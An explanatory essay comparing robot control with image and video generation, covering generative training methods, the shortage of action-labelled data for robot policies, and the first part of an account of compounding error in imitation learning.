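# Why controlling a robot is harder for AI than generating images, video or animation

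## What is being compared: making a picture and moving a body

Generative models are neural networks that produce new images, video, text or sound resembling their training data. Over the past few years they have become good enough to turn a typed sentence into a convincing photograph or short film. The networks that control robots belong to the same family and have also improved quickly, but robots that can do general housework are still rare. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence task by task in *Where Autonomy Works* and found that most jobs in which a robot has to handle or assemble objects are still largely confined to the laboratory, and that robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person.

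Manipulation is roboticists' term for moving and using objects by touching them. Folding a towel is a good test case because, by the end of 2026, video generators could show hands folding one and some robots could fold a real one, so we can compare what each result requires. The French company Gobano Robotics ran its robot for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, where it folded white towels with a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput, according to *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026).

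### From request to result

When someone types "a pair of hands folds a white towel on a wooden table" into a video generator, one network turns the words into a list of numbers. The generator starts from random noise that represents the whole clip, usually in a compressed form that another network later expands into pixels. It refines this noise over a number of steps, using the numbers for the text to guide each one. No real towel moves during this process, so if a finger merges with the hem, the user can throw the clip away and generate another.

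The ability to refine noise comes from training. Engineers collect a very large number of images and videos with captions, spoil them with random noise, and train the network to undo the damage. In the version called flow matching, let $x$ be a training clip, $\epsilon$ a block of pure noise of the same size, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. The spoiled clip is the mixture

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x,$$

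and the direction that leads from noise to clip is $x-\epsilon$. The network $v$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$, and training adjusts it to make the average of $\|v(x_t,t,c)-(x-\epsilon)\|^2$ as small as possible. To generate a new clip, the program begins with noise at $t=0$ and takes small steps in whatever direction the network gives, until $t=1$. Diffusion models, the slightly older relative, mix in the noise on a different schedule and usually predict the noise itself, but the procedure is much the same. Nothing in that formula refers to weight, grip or force. The network does well when its output resembles the kind of clip that goes with such a caption.

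Now suppose someone tells a robot to fold the towel. The program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next is its policy. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write a policy as a probability distribution,

$$p(a_{t+1:t+k}\mid o_t,\,l),$$

where $t$ now counts moments in time. The observation $o_t$ contains the current camera images and the robot's own joint positions, $l$ is an optional instruction in words, and the output is a sequence of $k$ future actions, meaning commands to the motors. Such a sequence has the name action chunk. The robot carries out the chunk, or part of it. The gripper closes on a corner of the towel, or on two layers where it wanted one, or on air. Then the sensors report again, the policy computes another chunk from the new readings, and the cycle goes on until the towel lies folded.

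The repeated sensing makes the job possible because it lets the robot recover from problems such as a failed grasp, which a video generator never encounters. Gobano describes its robot's ability to recognise and correct a mistake without human help as a core part of the system. The humanoid in Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* picks towels from a mixed pile and adjusts its folding strategy as it goes.

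Robot policies learn mostly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, often with virtual-reality equipment, while a computer records the sensor readings and motor commands. Training a policy to copy these recordings is called imitation learning, and it now very often uses the same method as image generation. If the clip $x$ in the formula above is replaced with an action chunk, and the caption $c$ with the robot's observation and instruction, the same training produces a network that refines random noise into motor commands.

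Borrowing the algorithm has a practical benefit. If half the demonstrators start folding from the left and half from the right, a network that predicts a single best answer tends to average the two and reach for the middle. A generative model can settle on one side. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Pan and colleagues that generative policies do better because their outputs stay closer to the set of movements that make sense for the task. Either way, the core algorithm does little to explain why pictures came first.

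### A canvas that answers back

Eric Jang, a roboticist who had worked at Google Brain, drew the distinction differently in 2022. He started from an older type of image generator that produces a picture one number at a time. The network chooses the red value of the first pixel, and the canvas takes on exactly that value. The network then reads that same value back from the canvas, chooses the green value, and continues this way until the picture is complete.

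Jang then treated the canvas as a record of a robot at work: a state of the world, an action, a reward (a number that scores how well things are going), the next state, and the next action. The network paints only the actions, a small part of the picture, and they appear on the canvas as commanded. The environment paints the reward and the next state, following rules the network cannot access. For a towel, those rules include the stiffness of the cloth and the friction of the table.

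When the black box paints something unexpected, the policy has to find an action that steers the picture back to the intended one. It must also work through the patches in order and cannot go back to edit an earlier one. Training is harder too, because the usual method traces an error backwards through every calculation to find which numbers in the network to change, and it cannot trace the error through the black box. Training then has to rely on trying variations and keeping the ones that work better.

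The comparison still holds up. Most video generators now refine all the frames of a short clip together, so an early frame can still change to suit a later one, which gives the painter an even greater advantage than Jang described. Imitation learning narrows the gap, because a recording supplies the right action for every moment and training can skip the black box altogether, but the robot still has to deal with the black box as soon as it starts to move.

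### What "harder" can mean

People who call robot control harder than image generation may be talking about the training data. Lambert (2023) observed in *Can robotics take off like GenAI* that roboticists generally cannot scrape their datasets from the web and have to build them. There are enormous numbers of videos of people doing housework, but they do not give the detailed motions, according to the roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. He adds that getting from a flat image to three dimensions is very hard in general.

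A different claim is that robot control tolerates less error. A generated clip of a towel can still serve its purpose if the hem wavers by a few pixels, but a gripper that closes a centimetre short of a real hem picks up nothing. People who call robot control harder may also mean that progress is slow to measure. Computers can produce and score thousands of images in parallel, while a robot has to fold a real towel in real time and somebody has to crumple it up again. Jang estimated that measuring a success rate precisely takes minutes for an image model and months for a robot.

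In practice, a task can be hard in one of these senses but not in another. A robot can practise thousands of times faster in simulation than in the physical world, which makes it easier to collect data and run tests. But simulation doesn't increase the robot's tolerance of error, and a task that is easy in the simulator can fail in reality because of friction, squishy materials or odd lighting. Warehouses instead reduce the precision a robot needs. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of picking and unloading robots there at over 99%. They attribute this to the simplicity of the job and a stable environment that operators can design around the robot.

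It is tempting to add the size of the output to the list, on the theory that a body is a more complicated thing to specify than a picture. The arithmetic goes the other way. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three colour channels, and at 8 bits per channel it takes

$$64 \times 64 \times 3 \times 8 = 98{,}304 \text{ bits}.$$

A robot with 14 joints, given 50 successive commands at 8 bits each, needs

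$$14 \times 50 \times 8 = 5{,}600 \text{ bits}.$$

The image is more than 17 times as large, and it is only a thumbnail. One second of uncompressed video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames comes to about 531 million bits. Raw counts exaggerate, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and ordinary compression exploits that, but a compressed second of such video still runs to millions of bits. (Jang's own slide put the 64 by 64 image at 36,864 bits. That figure corresponds to 3 bits per channel, although he described it as 8.)

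By size, then, rendering is the harder task, and it does take a great deal of computation. Jang also used bits to measure how many distinct tasks a robot could be asked to do. He got about 7 bits for a system with 100 tasks and about 10 for one with 550, against tens of thousands for an image or a page of text. He rightly warned that the two kinds of bit are not strictly comparable. The low numbers reflect how little robots could do in 2022. The count of motor commands also doesn't measure how much depends on each one. Most of a picture of a towel could change slightly without anyone minding, but a few wrong commands as a robot grasps a towel make it lose the corner.

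### Moravec's paradox

The idea that tasks easy for people are hard for machines is much older than image generators. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to "adult level performance" in checkers and intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, quotes the passage in full before disputing it.

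Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected such computers to cameras and robot arms, but the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By the time he was writing, two desk-sized chess computers from his university ranked among the world's top hundred players, though someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would, by his account, have been complex and unreliable.

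His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are very well organised for both, and we fail to notice the skill because everybody has it. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in the 1988 book, is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and we find it difficult because we are bad at it.

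Moravec based a forecast on this, measuring the deficit largely in computing power. He expected that the first universal robots, able to clean bathrooms and cook meals, would need about a billion operations per second and might appear between 2000 and 2010. The forecast was wrong, even though an ordinary phone now far exceeds that speed, so computing power cannot have been the only thing missing.

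Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects to Moravec's paradox itself. He writes that nobody has tested it, which would require taking a fair sample of tasks and plotting how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, and a sample that leaves them out will show a strong negative correlation even if none exists across all tasks. The forum essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* reaches the same diagnosis independently of any question about evolution, but still calls the observation useful.

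He doubts the evolutionary explanation too, and his best evidence is computer vision. People used to cite vision as a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning made machines much better at recognising objects, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out before Moravec's book appeared. Seeing is as ancient a skill as grasping, so age cannot explain why only one of them stayed difficult for machines.

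A shortage of data may explain it better. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) keeps a version of the evolutionary account (we handle objects so fluently that we cannot explain how, and so cannot program it or write it down) but treats the paradox as a problem of sparse data. The company, which builds general-purpose robot policies, took a set of household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, including using a key and turning a sock inside out. It trained its existing robot model further on each, using under nine hours of new data for most tasks, and the average success rate was 52%. A standard vision-language model, trained on images and text but without the company's earlier robot training, received the same further training and succeeded at none of the tasks, so what it had learned from images and text was evidently not enough.

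Even there, data was not the only limit. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, which no amount of training could change.

The same episode is a warning against treating the paradox as a forecast. Holson expected his challenges to take years, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A year later, as 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports, the American company Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 homes that were new to it, with no extra training for any of them. It handled 1,860 garments over several weeks, and 99.8% of its working time needed no remote control. (That is a share of time, and does not say how many garments came out properly folded.)

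Narayanan's point about sampling also applies to the towel, which is a hand-picked example. One could instead pick a factory arm, which welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times without trouble. The claim worth defending is therefore narrower than the paradox and covers only the manipulation of varied objects in places that nobody has arranged for the robot.

### The argument

Stated as premises, the case runs as follows.

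1. Robots lack data with actions. Captioned pictures are abundant, but recordings that pair what a robot sensed with what its motors did are scarce, and people have to make them.
2. A robot's errors feed back. Each wrong movement changes the scene from which the next movement has to start.
3. A robot must act on time, because the cloth goes on sliding while the computer works.
4. Contact is uncertain. Friction, stiffness and grip settle the outcome, and a camera shows them poorly or not at all.
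5. Realistic images do not carry the missing information. A clip can look right and still leave open which forces and joint movements would produce it.
6. Reliability is costly to reach and costly to prove, since every real trial uses up time on a real machine.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Feedback, timing, contact and testing would make robots difficult regardless of progress in image generation. But if what a video generator has learned about how towels move could easily be turned into motor commands, the shortage of recorded actions would matter much less, and better video would soon mean better robots. Hou and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it could. They argue that a predicted future that looks plausible but does not match the robot's action is of limited value for control.

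If the premises hold, progress in visual generation does not transfer directly to robots. It can still help indirectly, once somebody supplies the actions.

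## Data: the internet holds pictures but not motor commands

An image generator can train directly on a photograph of a folded towel from a shop's website, because it is already an example of what the generator should produce. The photograph serves as the $x$ in the flow-matching formula. A robot policy also needs motor commands, and practically none of the many towel-folding videos online include them, so somebody has to supply the commands.

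### What a video leaves out

Roboticists call the recorded command that belongs to an observation its action label. To see what goes missing without it, let $o_t$ be one frame of a video and $o_{t+1}$ the next. A network that trains on enough video learns how likely each next frame is, and that probability mixes two things:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)=\sum_a p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a)\,p(a\mid o_t).$$

The factor $p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a)$ describes how the world responds to an action $a$, and $p(a\mid o_t)$ describes what people tend to do in situation $o_t$. Video determines only the sum of their product over all actions, and many combinations of the two factors would produce the same footage. A robot has to choose $a$ itself, so it needs to know either how the world responds or which actions worked for someone else.

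A video of a hand lifting the corner of the towel shows roughly where the fingers went but not how hard they squeezed. Grip force matters even for a robot controlled by position commands. Suppose the computer tells a gripper to close completely. The cloth stops the fingers three millimetres apart, but the motor keeps pushing towards zero, and that push holds the towel. A recording of only the movement would give three millimetres, and a robot replaying that number would touch the cloth without gripping it. A good label therefore records the command, whereas a video shows only the movement, from one angle, of a hand that isn't the robot's.

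### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Goldberg teaches at Berkeley and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. He estimates how long a person would need to read and view all the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model.

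He credits the conversion to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and does not print the inputs, but it is easy to rebuild. Language models cut text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and a large model of 2024 trained on roughly 15 trillion of them. At 250 words a minute, day and night,

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 60\times 8{,}766}\approx 86{,}000\ \text{years},$$

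where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. Goldberg rounds this to the order of 100,000. The largest dataset of robot video with motor commands that he knew of held about one year of recording, which many people and robots had gathered in less than a year. At that pace, he wrote, a robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set would take 100,000 years.

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he instead describes the figure as the time it would take to read the text alone. The difference hardly matters, because the training sets of language models keep growing. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the biggest models' training sets at tens of trillions of tokens, and 30 trillion would take about 171,000 years to read.

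The weak point in the sum is the unit. It sets an hour of reading equal to an hour of moving. A reader gets through 20,000 tokens in an hour. A two-armed robot with 14 joints and 50 commands a second for each takes in

$$14\times 50\times 3{,}600 = 2{,}520{,}000$$

numbers in the same time, 126 times as many. If we count numbers instead of hours, the robot matches 15 trillion tokens after about 680 years. I would not trust that figure either, since a joint hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second and most commands nearly repeat the last one. Camera images push the count the other way. But a choice of unit that changes the answer more than a hundredfold makes the 100,000 years a poor forecast.

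Years are also a misleading unit because people can record in parallel. The 86,000 years are 750 million hours, which 375,000 people working full-time could record in one year. That workforce would be enormous but conceivable.

Goldberg thinks a robot will need much more data than a chatbot because its task is more complex. But much of a language model's training text is about subjects such as law, chemistry and football, which are irrelevant to handling a towel. Robot builders also commonly start from a vision-language model that can already recognise a towel, so they need new data mainly to teach movement.

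### Where action labels come from

Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, gives the cleanest labels because the recording comes from the body that will later do the job and needs no translation. But it is slow. Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation yield eight hours of data, and every operator ties up a robot. The recorded movements are also slower and less fluid than ordinary handwork, which the robotics company Generalist blames on poor visibility, delay and the lack of any feeling of force. The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, adds that teleoperated data tends to come from a narrow range of tasks and places.

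The Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, removes the robot and keeps its hand. A person holds a gripper like the robot's, with a camera on it, and does the job while software reconstructs the gripper's path through space. Xiaomi's engineers then write each action as a future pose relative to the present one,

$$a_{t+i}=T_t^{-1}\,\hat T_{t+i},$$

where $T_t$ is the gripper's current position and orientation and $\hat T_{t+i}$ is the target $i$ steps later. "Five centimetres forward" then has the same numbers whether a person or a robot arm holds the gripper. This keeps the fingers, the real objects and the natural speed of a human worker.

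Recordings made with a handheld gripper don't capture the limits of a robot's arm. A person using one can reach behind a washing machine at an angle that a robot's elbow doesn't allow, and the recording doesn't show that the robot couldn't make the same movement. The person can also feel cloth slipping, but a gripper with only a camera doesn't record that feeling.

First-person video of people can provide training data without a robot or a gripper. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026), a study from NVIDIA and two universities, used 20,854 hours of such footage, mostly from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the camera's motion and the positions of 21 points on each hand. Another program converted those points into joint angles within the limits of a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The resulting labels are noisy estimates, but the footage has a variety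 that is hard to match, with 9,869 scenes, 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects.

The same team measured how much the detail of the label matters. A policy trained on wrist motion alone did badly on every task, gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small fingertip errors often produced implausible joint angles, and the robot lost its grip on cards and bottle caps. Labels that gave full joint angles worked most consistently. The value of human video therefore depends heavily on how well software can recover the missing actions.

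Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he does not expect software to be able to convert its flat images to three dimensions in the foreseeable future. Companies have mostly got around this by commissioning new video designed for tracking. Even then, the data lack torque, touch and the motor limits of a particular wrist, as O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

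This recording has become an industry. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a seamstress in a garment factory who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera on her head. In August 2026 the robot company Figure launched an app that pays people to film their housework, and by October users had uploaded 37.5 million clips. An unnamed expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimates that filming costs about 100 yuan an hour, while preparing the same hour for training costs 500 to 700 yuan. Web text also needs cleaning, but it doesn't require estimating the positions of fingers, as this footage does.

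Robots that already do paid work are another source of data. They record their own commands, real surroundings and failures, so their data is at least as faithful as teleoperation data, but it lacks variety. Goldberg, who described the data gap, says that industry saves little of this data, partly because a welding robot repeats the same task all day. Ambi does save it, and by his account its machines gathered 22 years of recordings in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is 22 times the "largest" dataset in his own comparison, but nobody would expect a robot to learn to handle towels from it, so even in Goldberg's own example, hours of recording are not the real measure of the data's value.

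Simulators can generate labelled motion in bulk as well, but Goldberg finds them reliable for walking and flying and unreliable for handling objects.

### How large the collections are now

The best-known collections have grown a great deal since August 2025. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced Generalist's first large model in November 2025, with 270,000 hours of recordings and more than 10,000 being added each week. By April 2026, the company's GEN-1 model had half a million hours. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a robot model that learns from human video and robot recordings together. 易 (2026) breaks down its training data in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. The table converts the hours to years of continuous recording.

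| Collection | Hours | Years | Kind of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known to Goldberg, 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 | teleoperation | Goldberg |
| Xiaomi, robot part | 7,200 | 0.8 | real robots | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| GR00T 2, robot part | 23,500 | 2.7 | teleoperation | 易 |
| Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | 22 | working robots | Goldberg |
| Xiaomi, main part | 100,000 | 11 | handheld grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
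| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | devices that people hold or wear | Generalist |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | devices that people hold or wear | Generalist |
| GR00T 2, human part | 403,000 | 46 | first-person video | 易 |
| NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1,000,000 | 114 | first-person video with tracking | O’Shei |
| JD.com, planned by 2028 | 10,000,000 | 1,141 | video of people at work | 易 |

Almost all the growth is in recordings of people. Goldberg asked for video paired with robot commands, and by that strict standard the largest teleoperation dataset here holds less than three years of recordings. So the data gap may have narrowed a little or a hundredfold, depending on how well recordings of people can substitute for recordings of robots.

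### What more data buys

Several teams have tested this by training the same policy on increasing amounts of human data and then trying it on real robots. Xiaomi's engineers used 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings. They had 100,000 hours but lacked the computing budget to run the comparison at that size. Every version then received the same further training, mostly on real robots, and was tested on storing shoes, packing a bag, tidying a sofa and clearing a table in places it had never seen.

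A version trained without the gripper data succeeded 26% of the time. Adding 2,500 hours of that data raised the success rate to 53%, and the full 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 percentage points. The largest gain was on shoes, where the success rate rose from 0% to 75%.

With human video, Zheng and colleagues ran from 1,000 hours to 20,000 and used five difficult tasks for robot hands, among them separating a single card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. They also measured how far the network's predicted hand movements fell from the true ones on footage it had not seen, and fitted the error $L$ to the amount of data $D$:

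$$L = 0.024-0.003\,\ln D.$$

The paper defines $D$ in hours, but that cannot be right, because the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours. With $D$ in thousands of hours, it gives plausible errors of 0.024 at the low end and 0.015 at the high end. The fit is almost perfect, but the curve has two parameters and was fitted to only five points. It also predicts zero error at about three million hours, only three times what NVIDIA already holds. No network will predict human hand movements perfectly, so the curve has to flatten before then.

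Generalist fits a power law instead, $L(D)=(D_c/D)^{\alpha}$, where $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants for a given task. Under this rule the error keeps shrinking with more data but never reaches zero, and progress can be slow. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, for example, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. The company found this pattern in all 16 groups of tasks it tried, and models with more pretraining also succeeded more often in blind comparisons on real robots. It also found that a network with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while larger ones kept improving.

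Results from NVIDIA and GigaWorld in November 2026 also suggest that more human video helps. GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA added human video. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tests this most cleanly, because it kept the robot data, simulated data and amount of training fixed while increasing human video from zero to 7,831 hours. Success rate and partial progress both improved at each of the four steps, on four tasks with 20 trials each.

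Each doubling of the training data still brings gains. By that measure, Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns, and Xiaomi reports no sign of saturation. But the gain per hour of data falls steeply, as a logarithmic law implies. In Xiaomi's test, the first 2,500 hours raised the success rate by about 11 points per thousand hours, and the last 10,000 raised it by 0.6 points per thousand. Language models improved under a similar law for years, but their developers could double the data by copying more of the web, while a robotics company has to pay someone to produce each new hour.

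The most impressive success rates come from Generalist, which reports that GEN-1 reaches 99%, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a network with no pretraining, after about one hour of robot data per task. These averages match the scores for the three tasks on which it publishes full results: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also had better algorithms, more computing power and some learning from the robot's own practice, so we can't credit the whole jump to data. In August 2026 the company published *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. GEN-1.5 learned simple tasks, such as opening a jar, from a single demonstration with 59% success, and reached 83% after a brief round of training on five minutes of data.

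Specialised robot models do worse on harder tests. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that includes tasks needing precision and memory, Xiaomi's policy led the specialised models in its comparison with an average success rate of 13.9%. 易 also reports Anthropic's figure for its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. The two scores do not necessarily cover the same tasks, but the difference is large. General models can be very slow, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another benchmark, RoboLab-120, but needed 18.56 seconds for a single round of computation. It looks as though a model that reasons well can make up for a good deal of missing robot data, as long as the object stays still during the computation.

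### Variety and quality

Hours are a poor measure of how useful footage is. The seamstress's camera records a lot about how cloth behaves under a needle on the first day, but very little that is new on the hundredth. Hu and colleagues, whose work Zheng and colleagues cite, found that robots cope better with new situations as their training data covers more rooms and objects, whereas extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stop helping.

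Generalist concludes from its own trials that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. It trained models on eight collections from three data suppliers and compared their errors. On dexterity tasks, the gap between the best and worst collections was under 5%. The ranking also depended on the measure. A blend of two collections had the worst average prediction error but ranked at or near the top on a second measure, which penalises a model for proposing actions far from anything the demonstrator did. The trials are decent evidence that the mixture of data changes what a model learns, but weaker evidence about how much variety matters compared with hours of data, because the differences are so small.

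Goldberg's comparison could therefore understate or overstate how much data robots need. The internet's great strength is that millions of people wrote about different things, so a robot dataset that matched it in hours but came from a few hundred kitchens would still fall short. But a well-chosen million hours may be worth more than ten million carelessly collected ones, in which case 750 million hours is the wrong target.

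### Can people stand in for robots?

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued against relying on substitutes for real robot data in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. People adopted simulation, human video and handheld grippers to avoid the expense of collecting that data. Levine compared these substitutes to a spork, which works poorly as both a spoon and a fork.

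Levine argues that substitute data helps only with behaviour that works on the robot and looks alike in the substitute and robot data. People have to engineer that overlap, for example by building a handheld gripper that resembles the robot's. A more powerful model is better at distinguishing the two kinds of data by their remaining differences, so it learns from them separately and transfers less from one to the other. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but doing so weakens it. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement robot data but cannot replace it. He later told a commenter that many readers had found the essay obvious, but that about half of them thought it was obviously right and half thought it was obviously wrong.

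The results so far mostly go against the idea that more powerful models will treat handheld recordings as unrelated to robot control. When Xiaomi enlarged its network from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, with the same gripper data, success on real robots rose from 61% to 79%. If the idea were right, success should have stalled or dropped. Zheng and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which training on many different robots made a policy better able to learn from people. A reader commenting on Levine's essay also objected that a human hand is closer to a dexterous robot hand than a robot's own two-fingered gripper is.

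Still, every successful method described here uses some robot data. Xiaomi's used 7,200 hours. Zheng and colleagues needed only about four hours of teleoperation, plus a little for each new task. They used the four hours in a middle training stage, alongside 50 hours of people doing matching tasks in front of the same cameras. After that training, the robot folded a shirt with 88% success using one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Versions trained without the human video or without the middle stage failed. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 also needs some general motion data from the robot it will control.

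I think Levine is right that substitutes don't fully replace real robot data, and those who scale human data are right that robot data can be a small share of the total. They still disagree about behaviour outside the overlap between what people and robots can do. Recordings of people don't teach a robot to use a wrist that spins without limit or to sense the strain on its own motors. An episode of the podcast Automated describes Levine as now emphasizing the right real-world data and systems that improve once they are in use, which brings him quite close to Goldberg.

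### Engineering first

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that anyone will wait for it. He proposes using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering to get robots into paid work now, and letting them collect the data as they go.

In practice this means dividing a job into modules. One program finds the parcel, another calculates which joint angles bring the gripper to it, and a third plans a path that avoids the shelf. Engineers can test and repair each module separately, which is difficult with a single network that turns images straight into commands. They use learned components where those work better. When the machine drops a parcel, which happens a few times an hour, a person steps in, and the recordings help improve the next version and develop related skills. Ambi went from sorting parcels to stacking them this way,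 and Goldberg cites the Waymo robotaxi as another example.

Collecting data from working robots is a sound way to build a business, but a slow way to close the gap as Goldberg defines it. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years, or 5.5 years of data per year, while Generalist was collecting about 59 per year at the end of 2025. The working robots' data is more faithful, but it covers parcels, and Goldberg does not explain how a chain of neighbouring skills leads from parcels to laundry.

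Roboticists across the field have had the same argument in public. In May 2025, the closing keynote of the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Atlanta was a formal debate moderated by Goldberg. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later published it as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the positions.

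Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT favored learning from data. Rus argued that tasks such as folding laundry cannot be usefully described in equations, so a robot can learn them only from experience. Her laboratory uses sensors to record volunteers' fingertip pressure, gaze and muscle movement as they cook, which captures some of what ordinary video misses. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the number of demonstrations grew across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

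Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Billard argued that real-world data is rare, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly. Park wanted to build in known principles of motion and force so that robots would not have to learn them from examples. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining such models with learning from data, arguing that robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

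Events since then have weakened Billard's premise more than her conclusion. Data on human movement is no longer so rare, although data on force and touch still is. Kaelbling's objection has held up better. She warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't", and it is hard to detect that problem from an average success rate. The scaling laws are even less help, because they mostly measure how well a network predicts movements in a recording. In all of those recordings, a person kept the task more or less on course, so a robot that has just dropped the corner of a towel may be in a situation that no recording covers.

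## Feedback: why small errors grow when a robot acts on its own results

When a robot drops the corner of a towel, it has to choose its next movement based on the scene its mistake produced. If that movement is also slightly wrong, the scene changes again. Roboticists call this compounding error. Small mistakes lead a robot into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones.

Plain inaccuracy is the size of a policy's mistake at a single step when every earlier step has gone well. Most of the scaling laws are based on this measure, but a policy can do very well on it and still end up far from the towel.

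### One millimetre, fifty times

Suppose a gripper is moving towards the hem of a towel and each step adds 1 mm of error. Let $e_t$ be its distance from the intended path after $t$ steps, and let $a$ be the factor by which one step multiplies the error that is already there:

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+1\ \text{mm},\qquad e_0=0.$$

With $a=0.9$, the robot's corrections remove a tenth of the existing error at every step. With $a=1$, the existing error stays the same, which happens when a robot replays a recorded movement without looking. With $a=1.1$, the corrections add a tenth to the existing error at every step, because the hem appears at an odd angle, the policy misjudges it, and the gripper moves further off. After $T$ steps the error is $(a^T-1)/(a-1)$ millimetres, or $T$ millimetres when $a=1$.

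| Factor $a$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | First step with an error above 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | never |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | step 11 |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m | step 8 |

All three robots are equally inaccurate at each step, but with a limit of one centimetre, only the robot with $a=0.9$ gets the towel, and only just.

Better accuracy does little for the robot with $a=1.1$. Halving its error per step to 0.5 mm still leaves it 58 cm off after 50 steps. Only about seven steps later, it is as far off as it would have been at step 50 without the improvement. To stay within a centimetre for 50 steps, it would need an error of less than 0.009 mm per step.

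Real errors do not all point the same way, so some cancel. If each step's 1 mm error had a random sign, the typical error after 50 steps would be about 7 mm with $a=1$, but still about 26 cm with $a=1.1$.

### Copying an expert

An expert's recordings contain few crooked towels, and Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage that gap can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the trained policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. The task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs something between 0 and 1. If mistakes had no consequences, the policy would pay about $T\epsilon$ more than the expert. Ross and Bagnell proved only a much weaker guarantee,

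$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

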